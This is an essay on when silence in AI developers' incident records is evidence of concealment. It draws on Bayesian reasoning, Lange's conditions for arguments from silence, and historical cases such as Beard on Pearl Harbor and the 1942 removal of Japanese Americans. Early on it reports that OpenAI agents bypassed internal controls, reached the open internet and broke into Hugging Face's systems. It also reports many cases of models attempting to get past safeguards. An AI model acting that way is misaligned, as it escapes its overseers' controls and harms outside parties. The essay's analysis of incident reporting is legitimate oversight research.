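# When missing incident reports from AI developers are evidence of concealment

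## What an empty incident record can and cannot show

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of some of their safety incidents but not others. Regulators, journalists and public databases add their own reports, but the record still has large gaps, and a developer may go months without publishing an incident. It may have had few or no incidents in that time, or it may have had several and concealed them. A reader who concludes without other evidence that the developer concealed incidents risks what the historian David Hackett Fischer called the furtive fallacy, the habit of assuming that the facts that matter are secret and sinister.

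By itself, an empty record usually makes it slightly less likely that an incident occurred and slightly more likely that the developer concealed one. These changes in probability are normally too small to act on, and they become large only when the reader had good reason to expect a report.

Empty incident records are also very common. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), found published security incidents or concerns for only five of them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results. Anyone who treats an empty record as suspicious will therefore suspect most of the industry, which may be right but doesn't help distinguish one developer from another.

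### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or its developer's handling of it, caused harm, broke a limit set for it, or came close to doing so. The *incident record* is all the reports of incidents that developers, regulators, databases and the press have published by a given date. *Silence* means that the record contains no report by a given developer about a given kind of incident in a given period. *Concealment* means withholding or misdescribing a known incident to keep it from people entitled to know.

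The definition of silence specifies a *kind* of incident because the word "incident" alone is too broad. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards. Some cases come from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most had no known harmful effect in the real world. If all of these count, a large developer probably never has a quarter without an incident, so readers can assume one occurred without checking the record. If only break-ins to other companies' systems count, a quarter without one is a real possibility, and the record may help readers judge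 whether one occurred.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown for almost half of reported incidents. So a developer can stay silent about a failure that the press has already described, without readers being able to tell whose system failed.

### Six explanations of silence

Suppose a developer has published nothing about break-ins for three months. The plainest explanation is that there were none.

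An incident record can also be empty because an incident occurred and nobody at the developer recognised it. According to Mills, developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs on their models, or more, and somebody has to find the bad ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research centre on AI governance, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from the developers. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see what a developer might not, though this does not prove that the developers had missed those incidents.

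A third possibility is that the developer knew of the incident and judged it not reportable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that many anomalies and near misses should fall below the threshold for a formal report, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its members would have to file those reports, so one would expect them to favour a high threshold. Still, with tens of thousands of candidate events, the concern about volume is fair.

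Even a serious incident may fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen, Mills reports. But California officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, and LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered disclosure under existing state laws. OpenAI published an account anyway, but another developer might have kept a similar incident quiet on its lawyers' advice.

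An incident record may also be empty because the developer is still investigating and intends to publish later. Even reporting to an authority can take a long time. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the timetable in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines that presuppose a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. It has a point, but avoiding such deadlines lengthens the period in which outsiders cannot tell an investigation from a cover-up.

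The developer may also have reported in confidence. A report to an authority need not reach the public, so a regulator may hold a full account of an event on which the developer's website has nothing. (The Forum's member firms also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share some safety information with one another. A developer's rivals may therefore know more about its troubles than its customers do, although telling a rival is no substitute for telling a regulator.)

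The last possible explanation for an empty record is concealment. Concealment differs from an honest judgement that an incident is not reportable because it depends on the developer's motive and on somebody else's right to know. For example, a developer conceals a break-in if it calls it minor to keep a regulator from hearing what the regulator has a right to hear, but not if it believes the break-in was minor, even if that judgement is bad. An empty record shows neither the motive nor the right. In the United States, that right is often missing. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly if it has not yet caused concrete harm. A developer that discovers something alarming in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the event also involves something like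 a data breach or an effect on investors. Without a legal duty, the right to know has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract or the developer's own promise.

### Lange's conditions

Historians met this problem long before AI developers existed. An *argument from silence* infers something from a source's failure to mention it: no chronicle records the battle, so there was no battle. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange collected the conditions under which such an argument is reasonable. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, sets out the three:

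1. A document survives, and it does not mention the event.
2. The author of the document meant to list every event of that class.
3. The event is one that the author could not have overlooked, had it occurred.

Even when all three hold, Lange regarded the argument as suggestive and never conclusive. Duncan's example is the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which did not bark on the night a horse disappeared. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that Holmes takes a lot for granted, since the dog might have been asleep, drugged, or quieted with food, and the witnesses might have missed a bark.

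For a developer, the first condition is that there is a publication in which the incident would have appeared. Often there is none. Developers of only four agents in the AI Agent Index publish a system card (a formal document on safety and evaluation) specific to the agent. The second condition is that the developer committed to reporting everything of this kind. Selected case studies on a company blog come with no such commitment, so a reader can infer very little from what they omit. The third condition is that the developer would have known about the incident.

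An incident may also be missing because the developer did not think it worth reporting. Lange does not list this possibility, but Lange's second condition rules it out, since an author who means to list everything will include trivial incidents too. If the developer has not undertaken to list everything, the possibility matters a great deal. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, a study of how archaeologists reason from missing finds, mentions among historians' standard worries that a past writer might not have bothered to record something.

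*Silent Signals* (2006), a post on the economics site Econlib, proposes that silence is informative if people who know something are, on average, better off speaking and people who don't are better off silent. A blank exam answer suggests ignorance because a student who knew the answer would gain marks by writing it down. A mathematics student who never mentions Tolstoy may still know about him, since they have no incentive to bring him up. Developers that know of an incident often have an incentive to stay silent, because reporting it may lose them customers or bring in a regulator. In those cases, a developer's silence is only weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

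Historians use Lange's conditions to conclude that an event did not happen, but the conditions also matter to a reader who suspects concealment. If the developer would have known of an incident, had undertaken to report it and thought it worth reporting, then only delay or a confidential report could innocently explain why an incident that occurred is missing from the record. Apart from these, the main possibilities are that no incident occurred or that the developer hid one. The conditions cannot settle which is true, so the reader needs probabilities to compare them.

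### Two results

The *prior* is the probability a reader assigns to a claim before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

Let S be silence, I an incident of the relevant kind, and C a concealed incident. Bayes' theorem gives

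P(I given S) = P(S given I) × P(I) / P(S).

Assume that a developer without incidents is always silent, as it will be if it publishes only when there is something to publish. Then P(S given not-I) is 1. The overall probability of silence, P(S), is a weighted average of P(S given I) and 1, so it cannot be smaller than P(S given I). The fraction P(S given I) / P(S) is therefore at most 1, and it follows that

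P(I given S) ≤ P(I).

Under that assumption, silence never raises the probability that an incident occurred. It leaves the probability unchanged only if the developer would have stayed silent about every incident, or if the reader was already certain whether one had occurred. A reader who treats a published report as evidence that an incident occurred cannot also treat the lack of a report as evidence for the same conclusion.

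Concealment behaves differently. Take C to mean withholding. (A developer that publishes a false account has also concealed something, but it has not been silent, and the reader then has a document to check.) A developer that withholds an incident is silent about it, so P(S given C) is 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to

P(C given S) = P(C) / P(S).

Silence multiplies the probability of concealment, P(C), by 1/P(S). Since P(S) is at most 1, silence never lowers that probability, but where silence is common, the factor is close to 1. If the five agents in 30 with published incidents or concerns were a fair guide to how often records are empty, P(S) would be 25/30 and the factor would be 1.2. A 5% probability of concealment would then rise to 6%.

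### An example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the quantities fit together. Of 100 developer-quarters (one developer over three months), 40 contain one incident of the relevant kind. The developers published 6 of those incidents. The other 34 went unpublished for the reasons in the table, so 94 quarters have no published incident.

| What happened in the quarter | Quarters out of 100 | Share of the 94 silent quarters |
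|---|---|---|
| No incident | 60 | 63.8% |
| Unnoticed incident | 20 | 21.3% |
| Incident judged not reportable | 6 | 6.4% |
| Delayed report | 4 | 4.3% |
| Report in confidence to an authority | 2 | 2.1% |
| Concealed incident | 2 | 2.1% |
| Published incident | 6 | none |

An empty record should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of an incident in a given quarter from 40% to 36% (34 in 94), and raise the estimate for concealment from 2% to 2.1% (2 in 94). Both estimates change because an empty record rules out the 6 in every 100 quarters that have a published incident, none of which involved concealment.

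A blank record makes every explanation for it more likely by the same factor, 100/94, or about 6%. That applies equally to concealment, to nothing having happened, and to nobody having noticed, so the record is not evidence for one of them over another.

For the same reason, an empty record does little to settle a disagreement between two readers about concealment. Suppose a more cynical reader thinks that 20 of the incidents were concealed and only 2 went unnoticed, with everything else unchanged. After seeing the empty record, that reader raises their estimate of the probability of concealment from 20% to 21.3%, which is still ten times the first reader's estimate.

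Other evidence can shift the probability of concealment much further. Suppose the press establishes that an incident occurred in one of the silent quarters. Concealment then accounts for 2 cases in 34, or about 6%. If internal messages show that the developer knew, the unnoticed incidents drop out and the figure is 2 in 14, or about 14%. If the developer also regarded the incident as reportable, it is 2 in 8, or 25%. If no authority received a report either, it is 2 in 6, or about 33%, and the only innocent explanation left is that a report was on its way. The figure rises because the reader learns more about the event and about what the developer knew, while the silence itself stays the same.

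### When silence is strong evidence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples of bad reasoning from missing evidence are weak rather than unsound. How weak they are depends on how probable a report would have been. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew split that probability into three parts: the chance that the author noticed the event, the chance that an author who noticed it recorded it, and the chance that the record survived and reached today's historians. Multiplying the three gives the approximate chance of finding a report if the event occurred.

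The chance of finding a report of an incident is the product of the chances that the developer noticed it, that the developer published a report, and that the report survives. This product shrinks quickly as the three chances fall. If an incident was as likely as not and each chance is 0.9, finding no report raises the probability that there was no incident from 0.5 to 0.79. If each chance is 0.67, the probability rises only to 0.59. In the invented example, developers noticed 20 of the 40 incidents and published reports on 6 of those 20. Even if every published report survives, the chance of finding a report of a given incident is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, so the chance of finding none is 0.85. If there was no incident, the chance of finding no report is 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of no incident is 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18.

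Wallach's archaeological figures show how little that is. If a systematic excavation has an 80% chance of detecting traces of settlement, and there is a 10% chance that stray traces lie on a site nobody occupied, finding nothing favours "nobody lived here" by a ratio of 4.6. For a single walk across the surface, with a 20% chance of detection, the ratio is about 1.2, and Wallach does not think that finding nothing on such a walk supports much of a conclusion. In the invented example, a developer's empty record is about as informative as finding nothing on the walk.

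Better reporting would make silence more reassuring. Its effect on suspicion is smaller than one might think, because the quarters without incidents remain silent however strict the rules are. P(S) can never fall below P(not-I) + P(C), so the probability of concealment given silence can never exceed

P(C) / (P(not-I) + P(C)).

If 60 quarters are clean and 2 contain concealed incidents, the chance that a silent quarter contains a concealed incident is at most 2 in 62, or about 3%. Even if developers publish all their other incidents immediately, so that Lange's conditions hold about as well as they ever could, a silent quarter is still 30 times as likely to be clean.

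Silence can be stronger evidence of concealment when incidents are frequent. If 90 of 100 quarters contained an incident, and developers concealed 2 and published the other 88, then 12 quarters would have no published incident, and 2 of those 12 would involve concealment. Silence would therefore raise the probability of concealment in a given quarter from 2% to about 17%. An increase this large requires both that incidents occur in nearly every period and that the developer publishes nearly all of them. The second condition is hard to assume of a developer already suspected of hiding incidents.

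### Where the probabilities come from

Duncan objects that Bayes' theorem cannot produce numbers without numerical inputs, and that in practice the judgement rests on an expert's feel for the sources. Lange had the same doubt, because a historical event may be the only one of its type, which leaves nothing to count. Milstead proposes running the calculation with the highest and lowest probabilities a reasonable person would accept, then checking whether the conclusion still holds. That is sensible, but it does not fully meet the objection when the range is wide, as it is for AI developers, especially for the share of incidents that nobody notices.

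Both results hold for any figures, not just the invented ones, but the result about incidents also assumes that a developer without incidents is always silent. That assumption can fail, for instance if developers with a clean record would announce it. The more general rule is that silence favours an incident only if P(S given I) exceeds P(S given not-I). To apply this rule, a reader needs to know how often incidents occur, how many of them the developer notices, how often and how quickly it publishes the ones it knows of, and how often it deliberately withholds one.

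Unlike readers of ancient chronicles, readers of AI incident records sometimes learn later what happened while no incidents were being reported. A court, a regulator, an outside researcher or the developer itself eventually reveals it, and readers can then check what, if anything, the empty record was hiding. Cases of this kind, from the Second World War to the AI developers of 2026, test each of these quantities.

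## Charles Beard on Pearl Harbor and the historians' objection

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, killing about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, yet the attack surprised the commanders in Hawaii. After the war Congress published thousands of pages on how the attack had come about, but they did not settle the argument. The historian Charles Beard thought the attack resulted from President Franklin Roosevelt's secret policy of manoeuvring the United States into the war. *Historians' Fallacies* (Fischer, 1970) used Beard's book as an example of the furtive fallacy.

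Beard's task was in one respect easier than that of someone reading an AI developer's empty incident record. Everybody knew that the attack had happened and disagreed only about its explanation. The reader of an empty record has to infer that an incident happened as well as that the developer concealed it.

### The furtive fallacy

Fischer defines the fallacy as "the erroneous idea that facts of special significance are dark and dirty things". He discusses it in a chapter on how historians decide which facts matter, so the mistake begins before anyone proposes a cause. A historian who commits it passes over public votes and published budgets and looks for private dinners, assuming that whatever happened there must be what really mattered.

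The furtive fallacy often involves a conspiracy theory, but Fischer thinks it goes deeper. A conspiracy theory says that a particular group planned a particular result. The furtive fallacy combines a belief that things are never what they seem with a belief in original sin, and it doesn't require a group, since one official's hidden greed is enough. Fischer thinks everyone has a little of it. He calls its extreme form paranoia, but says he is not calling the historians he criticises paranoid.

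Much of the idea comes from Richard Hofstadter's *The Age of Reform* (1955), a history of American reform movements. Hofstadter wrote that the muckrakers, the journalists who exposed corruption in the early twentieth century, saw reality as the bribes, rebates and adulterated food that were hidden from view. Fischer finds the same habit of thought in historians of that period, including Beard.

He also claims that the fallacy is self-fulfilling: "Men who believe it begin to act furtively." He offers no example, and he concedes that the link between past outbreaks of suspicion and the disasters that sometimes followed them is unclear. The mechanism is plausible, though, because someone who believes that rivals settle everything in secret has a reason to keep secrets too. Something similar could happen with incident reports. If readers take every published incident as a hint of worse ones,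 a developer has less reason to publish any. This differs slightly from Fischer's claim, because the developer becomes furtive in response to other people's suspicion.

### Beard's case against Roosevelt

Beard made his name with *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution* (1913), which argued that nearly all of the small group of men who wrote the Constitution stood to profit from it. Fischer considers that book a very mild example of the fallacy, and thinks Beard's last major work, *President Roosevelt and the Coming of the War, 1941: A Study in Appearances and Realities* (1948), much worse.

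Beard published an attack on American intervention in Europe in September 1939, before he wrote about Pearl Harbor. According to American Heritage, a Gallup poll in the later 1930s had found that 70 percent of Americans thought it had been wrong to enter the First World War. Beard therefore started with a high prior for the claim that a president would lead the country into war by deception.

Beard built his case mostly from published material: speeches, newspapers, and the records of the congressional committee that had investigated Pearl Harbor. He began with the gap between Roosevelt's words and his actions. In the 1940 election campaign, the president promised not to send Americans into foreign wars. In 1941 his administration supplied Britain with arms and had the navy patrol the Atlantic. That September, Roosevelt told the country that a German submarine had fired first on the American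 destroyer *Greer*. He did not mention that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine for hours and reporting its position to a British aircraft.

Beard then turned to the Pacific. After meeting with Roosevelt on 25 November 1941, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the question was how to "maneuver" the Japanese "into the position of firing the first shot" without too much danger to the United States. The next day the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, gave Japan's envoys terms that Beard thought no government could have accepted. Beard concluded that Roosevelt had wanted Japan to strike first, because a reluctant public would then support the war. He did not claim, as some later writers did, that Roosevelt knew the target would be Pearl Harbor.

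The Atlantic half of this argument is well documented and gives fair reason to distrust Roosevelt's public statements. The Pacific half is much weaker, because no order, minute or witness recorded a decision to provoke an attack. Beard instead inferred intent, taking the terms of 26 November as a way of getting Japan to shoot. Those terms could equally have come from officials who had given up on a settlement and expected Japan to go to war whatever they wrote. In 1953 the historian Richard Current offered another reading of Stimson's diary entry. He argued that those at the meeting expected Japan to attack British or Dutch territory in South-East Asia, and that Stimson was worrying about how to persuade Americans that such an attack threatened them too. The entry is about as likely on either reading, so it is little help in choosing between them.

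The congressional committee's majority had reported finding no evidence that Roosevelt tricked or provoked Japan into attacking. Beard had reason to be dissatisfied with that, because some official records were still closed. In 1947 he complained that a few favoured historians would see records that others could not. Closed archives weaken any argument from a lack of evidence, but they weaken it for both sides, because nobody without access can tell which side the closed papers would support.

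Fischer blames Beard's idea of how history happens, without accusing him of dishonesty. He thinks Beard believed from 1913 to 1948 that the open record was an appearance, and that the reality behind it was a small group acting for undisclosed reasons. A historian who starts from that idea can quote every document accurately and still go wrong, because the idea determines which documents he considers important and what he assumes happened between them. In a footnote, Fischer cites the historian Cushing Strout's observation about Basil Rauch, one of Beard's critics. Rauch attacked Beard's "devil-theory" of Roosevelt by accusing Beard of deliberately falsifying the record, and so, in Strout's view, made up a devil-theory of Beard.

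### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, worked from much the same congressional volumes as Beard. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she explained the surprise without assuming a secret policy. She called a clue that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading material around it *noise*. She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals but too much noise to pick them out.

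One of her examples is a message of September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which parts of Pearl Harbor. In hindsight it looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships at Panama, in the Philippines and on the American west coast, and the officers who read the message took it for another such request. On 27 November the navy sent its Pacific commanders what it called a war warning, which listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. Most of the list was right, because Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor. The good evidence for those attacks helped to draw attention away from the evidence for an attack on Hawaii.

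Wohlstetter also describes a case in which analysts misread a silence. At the start of December, navy analysts in Hawaii had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers because they could no longer hear the carriers' radio traffic. The traffic had also faded earlier in 1941, and the analysts had concluded then that the ships were in home waters, using signals too weak to reach Hawaii. They assumed the same this time, but the carriers were crossing the Pacific under orders not to transmit. Because both explanations predicted the silence about equally well, the analysts should have remained as unsure as they were before the traffic faded.

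Wohlstetter's account is better supported than Beard's because it explains the many warnings that pointed to places other than Pearl Harbor. A plot to let Japan strike first would not require those warnings and does not explain them. Her account does not prove that nobody in Washington withheld information, but there is no need to assume that anyone did, since overworked people reading ambiguous messages would have produced much the same record.

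Her work also applies to hindsight about AI incidents. Once a developer has admitted a break-in, the log entry that recorded it looks unmistakable, and readers wonder whether someone ignored it on purpose. But the person who first saw the entry may have seen it among thousands of others that turned out to be unimportant.

### When a missing explanation becomes evidence

Fischer finds the same fallacy in the work of Forrest McDonald, one of Beard's ablest critics. In *E Pluribus Unum* (1965), McDonald attributed the compromise that made the Constitution possible to a secret bargain between Connecticut land speculators and South Carolina planters, struck on the evening of 30 June 1787. In his account, the bargain nearly collapsed when a delegate who knew about it got drunk with one who did not. Fischer finds no good evidence that the meetings took place and a good deal of evidence against the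 story, and he wonders whether McDonald meant it as a practical joke.

Beard at least had Stimson's diary, but a bolder version of the fallacy needs no documents. It treats the lack of a recorded explanation for an event as a sign that the cause was furtive. This version is usually traced to *Indian Esoteric Buddhism* (2002), by the historian of religion Ronald Davidson. The book is a social history of the Tantric movement in medieval India, not a study of historians' errors, so it is safer to read the general formula as a later summary than as Davidson's own doctrine.

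The problem could easily arise with Tantric Buddhism, because its origins are obscure and its teachers reserved much of their teaching for initiates. A historian who finds no evidence can always say that the practitioners hid it. Davidson instead explains the movement as a response to the breakup of Indian society into feudal domains. He points to economic crises and the loss of patrons, which leave traces that other historians can check.

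Like the inference from an empty incident record, the bolder version fails because an ordinary cause that nobody wrote down would leave the same gap as a secret one. It also implies, oddly, that the case for a secret grows stronger as the evidence gets thinner.

Some gaps are more informative. If an office kept a diary every day for ten years and the pages for one week are missing, an ordinary cause is less likely, because carelessness would probably have left other gaps too. The missing week is suspicious only because the rest of the diary is complete.

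### Secret politics and uneven archives

A historian too afraid of the furtive fallacy may miss real plots. Bale (2007), in *Political Paranoia Versus Political Realism*, argues that scholars neglect covert politics because they fail to separate it from bogus conspiracy theories. The villains of a conspiracy theory are wholly evil, never disagree, operate everywhere and direct the whole of history. According to *‘Conspiracy Theories’ and Clandestine Politics*, an earlier version of Bale's argument, real secret groups are numerous, compete with one another, quarrel internally and make mistakes, and most of them matter little.

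Some secret societies have mattered a great deal. Propaganda Due, or P2, was a secret masonic lodge led by Licio Gelli, a former fascist militiaman, that infiltrated Italy's security agencies. The Afrikaner Broederbond, a South African secret society, helped to establish apartheid and had great influence over the country's security services. A historian of either country who ignored these groups would misunderstand its politics. Bale accepts that treating everything important as hidden is a fallacy, but he thinks Fischer overcorrects by implying that nothing done in secret has real significance.

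That is unfair to Fischer, who accepts claims of hidden wrongdoing when somebody has documented them, as an example in his own book shows. The muckraking journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd had accused John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil of bribing officials, corrupting juries and using violence against competitors. When the historian Allan Nevins dismissed the accusations, another historian, Chester Destler, checked about 420 of Lloyd's footnotes and found all but ten fair and accurate. He also found 229 of 241 unsourced statements to be true. Fischer sides with Destler and mocks Nevins for replying that Rockefeller was religious and that juries had acquitted the men in question, since Lloyd had accused the company of corrupting juries.

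Bale's warning still applies to readers, though less to Fischer. A reader who has learned to laugh at conspiracy theories may dismiss a well-founded accusation of concealment without looking into it. But Bale's examples don't justify inferring concealment from silence. Historians know about the P2 lodge from positive evidence, not from a lack of newspaper coverage. Italian police searched Gelli's premises in 1981 and found a list of nearly a thousand names, and a parliamentary commission then collected more than a hundred volumes of documents and testimony.

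Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, raised a different difficulty in *Silencing the Past* (1995). He argued that silences enter history at four points: when people make the sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide afterwards which stories matter. Power affects all four. The people who own the record decide what goes into it, and they can leave things out without hiding anything.

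Trouillot's main case is the revolution in which the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, overthrew French rule. In 1790, some months before it began, a French colonist wrote to his wife that the slaves were obedient and that a revolt among them was impossible. He could not imagine that the people he ruled were capable of a conspiracy, so he took nothing he saw as a sign of one. He was not covering up a plot he knew about. A collection of such letters would contain no warnings, and a historian who took that as proof of calm would be badly wrong.

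Trouillot's argument makes a missing report weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, but no stronger evidence of concealment. If the people who keep a record are slow to notice what reflects badly on them, or unwilling to write it down, a report was never very likely and its absence means little. This applies to AI developers because they write most of the first-hand accounts of what their own systems do, and it gives readers a reason to want records that somebody else keeps.

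### Negative evidence

Fischer has a general rule against arguing from gaps in the evidence. The *fallacy of negative proof*, as he calls it, is assuming that something did not happen because there is no evidence that it did. "Negative evidence is a contradiction in terms", he writes, and is no evidence at all. His rule, which he calls the rule of affirmation, is that a historian who wants to show that something did not exist must find positive evidence that it did not or could not exist. If there is none, the historian has to live with the uncertainty.

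Under this rule, a reader may not infer from an AI developer's empty record either that the developer hid an incident or that it had none. Another of his rules puts the burden of proof on whoever makes an assertion, so a critic who alleges concealment and a developer that claims to have had no incidents would both have to prove their claims.

This is a good habit for people who write accusations or press releases, but it is too strong as an account of evidence. It also conflicts with a third rule on the same page, his rule of probability, under which every inference from evidence is probabilistic and the historian must weigh each claim against its alternatives. By that standard, a missing report is evidence, though most empty incident records are very weak evidence.

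The remedies that Fischer recommends also depend on absences. He criticises Mary and Oscar Handlin, historians of Massachusetts, for saying that they could find no meaningful correlation between the social conditions of towns and the towns' views on the state constitution of 1780. He argues that they should have calculated the correlation, because a low figure would have been positive evidence that the two were unconnected. But a low correlation is still the absence of a pattern. It is informative because the calculation covers all the towns, so a pattern would have appeared if there had been one. Similarly, he accepts evidence that other business took up all of a president's time as proof that a journalist did not call on the president. In practice, that evidence would be a full diary without the journalist's name in it.

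His disagreement with the probabilistic account is therefore smaller than it sounds. What he calls affirmative evidence is often a silence in a complete record, which is roughly what John Lange's conditions require. He rejects the kind of silence a historian reports after looking in a few places and finding nothing.

Fischer breaks the rule himself. He writes that there is no evidence that Beard deliberately falsified his account, and in the next sentence he attributes Beard's errors to false assumptions instead. That is a negative proof by his own definition, but it is also a sensible inference. Beard's critics had the book and its sources for more than twenty years and every motive to expose him, so they would probably have found proof if he had falsified his account.

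### Wilson and Cobb

The president and the journalist come from a real dispute. Woodrow Wilson is supposed to have sent for Frank Cobb, the editor of the *New York World*, in April 1917, on the night before he asked Congress to declare war on Germany, and told him that war would end tolerance and free speech in America. Cobb never wrote this down. In *President Wilson's Decision to Enter the War*, Anderson and Stallings, two journalists on his paper, reconstructed from memory what he had told them in June 1923. In their version, Cobb reached the White House at one in the morning and found Wilson exhausted, with the war message already typed.

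In 1967 the historian Jerold Auerbach argued that Wilson probably never spoke the words. The story was double hearsay, some of its phrases seemed to belong to a later date, and there was no evidence that Cobb had visited the White House that night. Fischer replied that Auerbach had shown only that the story might be false. He wrote that the lack of evidence for a visit was not evidence against one. He then looked for signs that Wilson had said such things to anyone else, and found a similar warning in the memoirs of Josephus Daniels, Wilson's navy secretary, who remembered Wilson saying early in 1917 that war would endanger free speech. Fischer admitted that the memoir was written late and that Daniels's memory was fallible, but thought it gave some support to the substance of Cobb's story.

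Arthur Link, Wilson's leading biographer, also defended the story, but a reviewer writing in *Before Lord Devlin* (1975) thought his defence had failed. Thomas Fleming, who had planned to open a book on the First World War with Cobb's visit, then checked the White House logs. He reports in History News Network's *Two of the Famous Stories About Woodrow Wilson* that they show no visit by Cobb on the night of 1 April, but do record one about two weeks earlier.

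The earlier entry makes the missing one stronger evidence against a visit, because it shows that the staff did log Cobb when he came. They might still have missed a caller at one in the morning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a visit that night was 50% before anyone opened the logs. If the staff recorded nine in ten callers at that hour, the missing entry lowers the probability to about 9%. If they recorded only half, it lowers the probability to about 33%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how carefully the staff kept the log at night.

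It counts only against the date. Several historians have moved the conversation back to the visit that the logs do record, and one of them concedes that Cobb may have embellished the story. Fleming objects that Wilson was not in such anguish at the time, because in February he had calmly told the social worker Jane Addams that entering the war would get him a seat at the peace conference. This is weak evidence, since a president may well show less doubt to a peace campaigner than to a friend. Fleming's more persuasive point is that all of the predictions had come true by the time Cobb told the story. Daniels's memoir, published in 1944, has the same weakness.

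Historians still use the conversation. Berg (2017), in *He Kept Us Out of War!*, quotes Cobb by way of Link's biography. What Wilson said to Cobb remains uncertain. But Auerbach was probably right about the night of 1 April, and the best evidence for that is an absence of the kind that Fischer had declared to be no evidence.

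## California in 1942: no sabotage read as a sign of a plot

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from designated areas. The army used it to remove more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Nobody had found any sabotage by Japanese Americans, but two of the officials who wanted them removed, General John DeWitt and California's attorney general, Earl Warren, argued that this made the danger greater.

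Warren and DeWitt had weaker grounds than Beard, who was trying to explain an actual attack. They inferred a secret plot from the fact that no sabotage had happened. The government they served was concealing evidence at the time, but nobody proved this for about forty years.

### Warren and DeWitt

DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, said in a telephone call in late January that the absence of sabotage was more or less ominous. He reasoned that because there had not been even sporadic attempts, somebody must be exercising control, and the sabotage would come on a mass scale. In his formal recommendation to Stimson, the secretary of war, on 14 February, he called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken".

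In 1980 Congress set up a commission to review the removal. In its chapter on the decision, which appears in the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, the commission found only two grounds for DeWitt's recommendation: his belief that ethnicity determines loyalty, and his claim that "indications" showed the Japanese were organised and ready to act. His best argument for that claim was that they had not acted yet. The commission could hardly imagine "a more vicious, less professional piece of military reasoning".

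Warren made the same argument a week later to a House committee that Congressman John Tolan had brought to San Francisco. In *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (Warren, 1942), he called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that sabotage was coming, timed like Pearl Harbor and the invasions of France, Denmark and Norway.

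Warren also brought maps. *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* records that he had asked district attorneys to mark all the land that Japanese people owned, occupied or controlled. The maps put Japanese farms next to airfields, railways, power lines and oil fields, and Warren thought this "something more than coincidence". But railways and power lines run past other farms too, and he did not show that other farmers lived any further from them. His best comparisons came from one county, Santa Barbara. The Santa Ynez Valley had good land but no strategic installations and no Japanese farmers. On the coastal plain, he said, Japanese people lived only beside places such as oil fields, the airport and the harbour, and not on the equally good land in between. Two areas of one county, chosen after the maps were drawn, are weak evidence. When a congressman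 asked whether the owners might simply have been shrewd investors, Warren said it was possible but he doubted it.

DeWitt's official report on the removal later repeated Warren's sentence about coincidence almost word for word. A reader of both might have thought a general and a civilian lawyer had reached the same view independently.

Both men already thought a *fifth column*, meaning secret supporters of an enemy inside a country, was likely. Warren had been warning about one since the spring of 1941, according to Bunk, a history website. False reports then increased suspicion. The navy secretary, Frank Knox, returned from Hawaii in December and told the press that fifth columnists had been more effective there than anywhere else in the war, except possibly Norway. The FBI's chief agent in Honolulu testified in secret to the first official inquiry into Pearl Harbor that there had been no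 sabotage during the raid. The inquiry's published report did not calm the fears Knox had raised, and a House committee later said that public agitation for removal began when the report came out.

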